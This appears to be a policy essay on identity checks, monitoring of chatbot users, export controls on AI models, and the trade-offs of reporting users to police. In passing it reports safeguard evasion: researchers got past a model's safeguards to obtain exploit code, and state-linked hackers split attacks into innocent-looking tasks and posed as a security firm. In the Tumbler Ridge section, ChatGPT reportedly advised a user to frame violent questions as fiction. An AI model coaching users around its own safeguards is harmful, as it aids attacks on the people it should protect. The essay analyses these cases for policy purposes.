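The standard reply to privacy objections is that these checks concern a few large companies. Heim and colleagues add that data protection laws such as the EU's are mainly meant to protect people, not companies. This reply is convincing for checks that apply only above a threshold of 10^26 operations. It is much weaker for the 2024 draft rule, which set a high threshold only for the reports on AI training. The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers in general, including someone in Lisbon who rented one small server for a website.

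Trade secrets are a more serious concern for companies. A report that a company will begin training in March on a certain number of chips would be valuable to its competitors, and a leak could be expensive. According to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts told President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that the French start-up Mistral AI had some influence on this view, but the objection may still be valid despite Mistral's commercial interest.

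Foreign governments also dislike that Washington could order an American provider to cut off one of their companies. Allison and Triolo expected comparisons with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data stored abroad, and with the mass surveillance that Snowden revealed. US officials could answer that the AI reports would affect only a handful of foreign companies, and that most leading developers in friendly democracies had already agreed to share such information voluntarily. This would not resolve the objection to cutoffs, because agreeing to share information does not imply accepting them.

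Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud providers would only confirm that a report had been made. This would keep most trade secrets away from Washington while giving each government evidence that the developer does not control. They think any worldwide system would eventually have to include China, and that Beijing would accept a joint arrangement more readily than an American one.

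The United States has instead acted alone, and its new rule applies to data centres worldwide. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the bureau released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

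## Identity checks and monitoring of people who use AI models

The new export rule applies to companies that use hundreds of chips, so it doesn't cover someone who only uses a chatbot. Usually only the model's developer can see who that person is and what they ask. In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers began to check both more closely, though mostly no law required it.

### Who has to show identification

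OpenAI introduced identity checks for businesses first. Since April 2025, customers who want to build software on its most advanced models have had to verify their organisation by having one person show a government ID. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer can't quickly open several new accounts with the same passport.

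In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system in ChatGPT that predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the time of day it is used and the age the user gave. If the system classifies a user as under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult who is misclassified can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. If the system misclassified 1 per cent of a billion adults, ten million people would have to either send a selfie or use the restricted version.

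Anthropic started asking some users of its model Claude for ID in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The request may appear when someone tries to use certain features, during routine checks or for other safety and compliance reasons, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. But the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that a company spokesperson said the policy affected only a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for suspected fraud but not fully blocked.

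Persona also handles these checks, and it stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the images, but does not give a number of days on its help page. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the policy that took effect on 8 July also covers facial geometry templates, measurements that software can use to recognise a face. If such data is stolen, people cannot change their face as they would a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

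Both companies also vet customers who want models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. It initially went only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the current version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. These checks come closer than any others on users to the principle that scrutiny should grow with power, because they apply only to people who ask for a more dangerous tool.

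### What the law requires

American privacy law restricts when companies may read their customers' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business and protecting the company's own property. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, thinks AI companies probably already monitor users lawfully under these exceptions. The law also allows, but does not require, a company to warn the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A company must report any child sexual abuse material it finds, but it doesn't have to look for it.

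Companies must also obey valid court orders. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to hand over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that could involve death or serious physical injury. Some states and countries require age checks, and dev.ua reports that Anthropic introduced its own for this reason. The companies chose most other measures themselves, including OpenAI's verification of organisations and its practice of referring violent users to the police. Anthropic's ID checks are harder to classify because the company lists legal obligations among its reasons but does not say which checks the law requires.

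### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government went much further in June 2026, when it tried to restrict two models by nationality. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order allowing developers to voluntarily have the government vet their most advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

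At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available.

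The order took effect immediately, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An IP address shows roughly where a person is, but not their citizenship, so it can't show that a user in Paris is American or that a user in Texas is French. Anthropic had started asking for ID only two months earlier, and only in some cases. It accepted driving licences, which many foreign residents of the United States hold. Many people use Claude through an employer's account or another company's software, so Anthropic may not know their names.

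Checking everyone would have taken a long time. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and its help page says verification typically takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, 100 million people would spend

100,000,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3 million hours

on the checks, before anyone dealt with blurred photos and expired passports.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. If so, barring foreigners from Fable protected very little, because they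 could do the same work with a model the order didn't cover. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

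The settlement therefore combined disclosure by the company with closer monitoring of its users, but included no public commitment to check nationality. Companies may prepare for such checks anyway. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer that already held all its users' passport details could obey a similar order without shutting down its model. American users would keep their access, but it would also be much easier for a government to exclude foreigners.

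### Suspended after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they completed its identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which relays reporting by the Russian news site Meduza, describes a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. The subscriber uploaded a Russian passport two days after a subscription payment and immediately lost access. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

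Nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions. Anthropic's published reasons for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location but not Russian citizenship. Some of these users may have opened their accounts in Russia, where Claude is not available, or broken another rule. People who had no trouble using a Russian passport also had little reason to post about it.

One user shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that staff had confirmed the finding. An innocent person who received this message could appeal, but wouldn't know which signals to explain. Bank customers who lose their accounts have much the same problem, but banks often have a legal duty to keep their suspicions secret, while Anthropic could choose to tell people more.

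### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The attack began at a family home and ended at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations (The Next Web, 2026). They banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for contacting the police.

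The ban didn't stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after the attack, when her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

OpenAI described its standard publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. The standard, quoted in Al-Sibai's article for the news site Futurism, was that the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By the time of O'Leary's letter on 26 February 2026, OpenAI had loosened that standard. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for a case to be referred, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company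 had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter. If it finished before the attack, rechecking accounts it had already banned might have led it to contact the police in time.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. About eight months before the attack, the police would have received disturbing conversations that, by OpenAI's account, showed no sign of an imminent plan. But they could have combined the conversations with whatever else they knew about the person, which OpenAI's staff could not do.

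OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In September, The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) described a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had told the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If this is accurate, the failure began with the model's answers, before the question of when to call the police arose. The Canadian Press also reported that the province's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

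### Canada's bill

Canada's government proposed the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. Despite pressure after the shooting, the bill would not force companies to report users to the police. Geist (2026) explains in *Everything All At Once* that a company would have to publish any criteria it uses to decide when to notify the police, and the number and circumstances of its notifications. A review after five years would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. Geist, a law professor, had argued for this approach because he thinks compulsory reporting of private conversations would encourage companies to spy on their users.

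The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to commit serious violence. It would have to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. This might help someone who is not yet dangerous enough to report, and a mistake would only briefly interrupt an innocent user.

Companies might still report more people than the bill requires. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, in The Epoch Times, argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue would push companies to monitor chats more closely and disclose more to the police. Banks already file defensive reports for similar reasons. Guidance on when to contact the police could reduce the uncertainty, and GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* says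 the new regulator could issue it. In early December 2026, a House of Commons committee had nearly finished its hearings and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### The case for monitoring users

The best argument for monitoring is that a developer may see an attack while someone is still preparing it. Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of the October breaches may have involved AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*,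 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Developers do catch some of this misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it linked them to the Chinese state. The hackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a security company. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes further cases between December 2025 and August 2026. The report finds that AI helps attackers at many stages of an operation, letting them work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources.

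Monitoring can also reveal activity outside the monitored service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model and was part of an effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned a lot from monitoring this user, but refusing to help does not seem to have stopped the campaign. In August 2026, OpenAI also banned pro-Russia accounts that were spreading pro-Kremlin content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

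These reports show that misuse is real but can't show how common it is, because companies choose which cases to publish and don't know what they missed. The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment also weakens the case for monitoring everyone. The Centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Helping hospitals and water companies fix their systems would protect them whichever model an attacker used.

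De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that existing law offers models for a carefully limited duty to report dangerous users. When a developer bans a dangerous user, that person can move to a competitor that knows nothing about them. A central reporting system could warn the other developers. One model is the law on child sexual abuse material, which American courts have upheld partly because it requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Under such a law, however, a company may choose not to search so that it has nothing to report.

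The Bank Secrecy Act is the other model, because it also makes banks keep records. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, noting that it covered specific kinds of transactions and did not let the government access the records directly without legal process. De Mello Barreto doubts that this reasoning fully covers chatbots, because conversations can expose a person's most intimate thoughts. In 2018 the court gave stronger protection to mobile phone location records, even though phone companies held them.

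He suggests automated scans only for specified catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A law could also ban bulk transfers of other conversations, set deletion dates, stop the police from using the data for lesser crimes and let users sue over abuses. With these limits, users might have more privacy than they do now, when each company largely decides what to monitor.

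### 1.2 million false flags

Even a very accurate detector makes a huge number of mistakes when almost everyone it checks is innocent. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose one user in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. There would be 1,200 dangerous users, and the detector would find

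1,200 × 0.9 = 1,080

It would also flag about

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000

innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. If the company sent every flag to the police, they would have to investigate more than 1,100 people to find one who was dangerous.

Companies therefore review flags in stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection followed by human review, which can lead to dismissal, closer examination or a ban. Users can appeal, and OpenAI refers some cases to the police. Suppose that each of two human reviews keeps 90 per cent of the dangerous users and clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones:

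| Stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| First human review | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
| Specialist review | 875 | 120 | 88% |

The final list is accurate enough for the police to use, but producing it takes a lot of work. At ten minutes per person, the first review would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 people working full time for a year. Employees would also have read the private conversations of 1.2 million innocent people. If the detector wrongly flagged different people every week, those numbers would grow quickly.

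Each review also misses some dangerous users, and in this example the company fails to report 325 of the 1,200. This kind of failure occurred in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the automated system flagged the account but the human reviewers decided not to refer it.

A company can loosen its standard, as OpenAI did, but it will report more innocent people. If the specialists reported 95 per cent of the dangerous users and cleared only 95 per cent of the innocent ones, they would report about 49 more dangerous people and 480 more innocent ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next, because armed officers at the door would harm an innocent family much more than a phone call to a worried parent.

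These error rates are invented, and the real results could easily be worse. The table is based on the assumption that human reviewers can recognise the detector's mistakes, but both may mistake a violent novel for a real threat. But a detector for something rarer and more specific than violent talk, such as repeated attempts to modify a particular virus, might wrongly flag far fewer people.

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could examine each one and would not need a detector to pick out suspects. Anthropic hosts six METR staff, and at that rate 60 people could cover ten companies. Unlike the subscriber in New Zealand, a wrongly accused company could read the accusation and hire lawyers to answer it.

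### What people stop asking

People who know that someone may be watching can become reluctant to look up lawful information. Penney (2016) tested this in *Chilling Effects* by tracking views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from the beginning of 2012 to August 2014. After Snowden's June 2013 leaks about mass surveillance, views fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how Penney measured the change, and their earlier upward trend reversed. Other groups of articles showed no similar fall.

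News events also affect which articles people read, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Reading about terrorism is legal, and voters need to understand it, so some of the reading people gave up was probably useful.

The evidence on chatbots is weaker. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users for a 2024 study and found that they weighed privacy against the usefulness of the answers, often with a poor understanding of what happened to their data. Al-Sibai describes an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. But ChatGPT's audience kept growing afterwards, so the disclosure didn't drive most people away.

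Total use is a poor test of whether a reporting policy makes users less open, because someone can keep using ChatGPT for recipes but stop telling it about violent thoughts. A company could instead compare how often users raised sensitive subjects before and after it announced a new policy. If troubled people became less open, the policy could prevent them from getting help and the police from getting warnings.

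### Models that nobody monitors

Attackers can also avoid these checks by switching to an open model, one whose weights are public. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but many attacks don't need the newest model. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduce the exploit.

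The National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. An ID check at sign-up does little about resale, since the person who passed it is not the one using the account. Perhaps monitoring by the leading companies has driven attackers to worse tools, which would be a partial success. But as the more careful criminals leave, the companies may increasingly be monitoring people who have nothing to hide.

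Monitoring can still catch careless attackers and those who need a leading model's abilities. That is a reason to focus it on the most dangerous capabilities, where attackers lose the most by switching to an open model, and to leave ordinary conversations alone.

### Looking at groups of conversations

Developers can also study misuse across groups of conversations instead of starting with individual users. Anthropic's system Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) uses a model to summarise conversations, leave out private details and group similar ones. Analysts see a description of each group, such as "help with tax forms", and its size, but don't have to read the conversations.

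Clio has helped Anthropic find networks of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam. It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other filters, such as flagging *Dungeons & Dragons* players' combat statistics. Correcting such an error could spare thousands of innocent people a review.

If analysts find a suspicious group, the company can investigate the accounts behind it, so users still depend on the company's rules about when to investigate. Clio also leaves out groups with too few people, because a very specific description could identify someone. As a result, the system is unlikely to find one person planning an attack alone.
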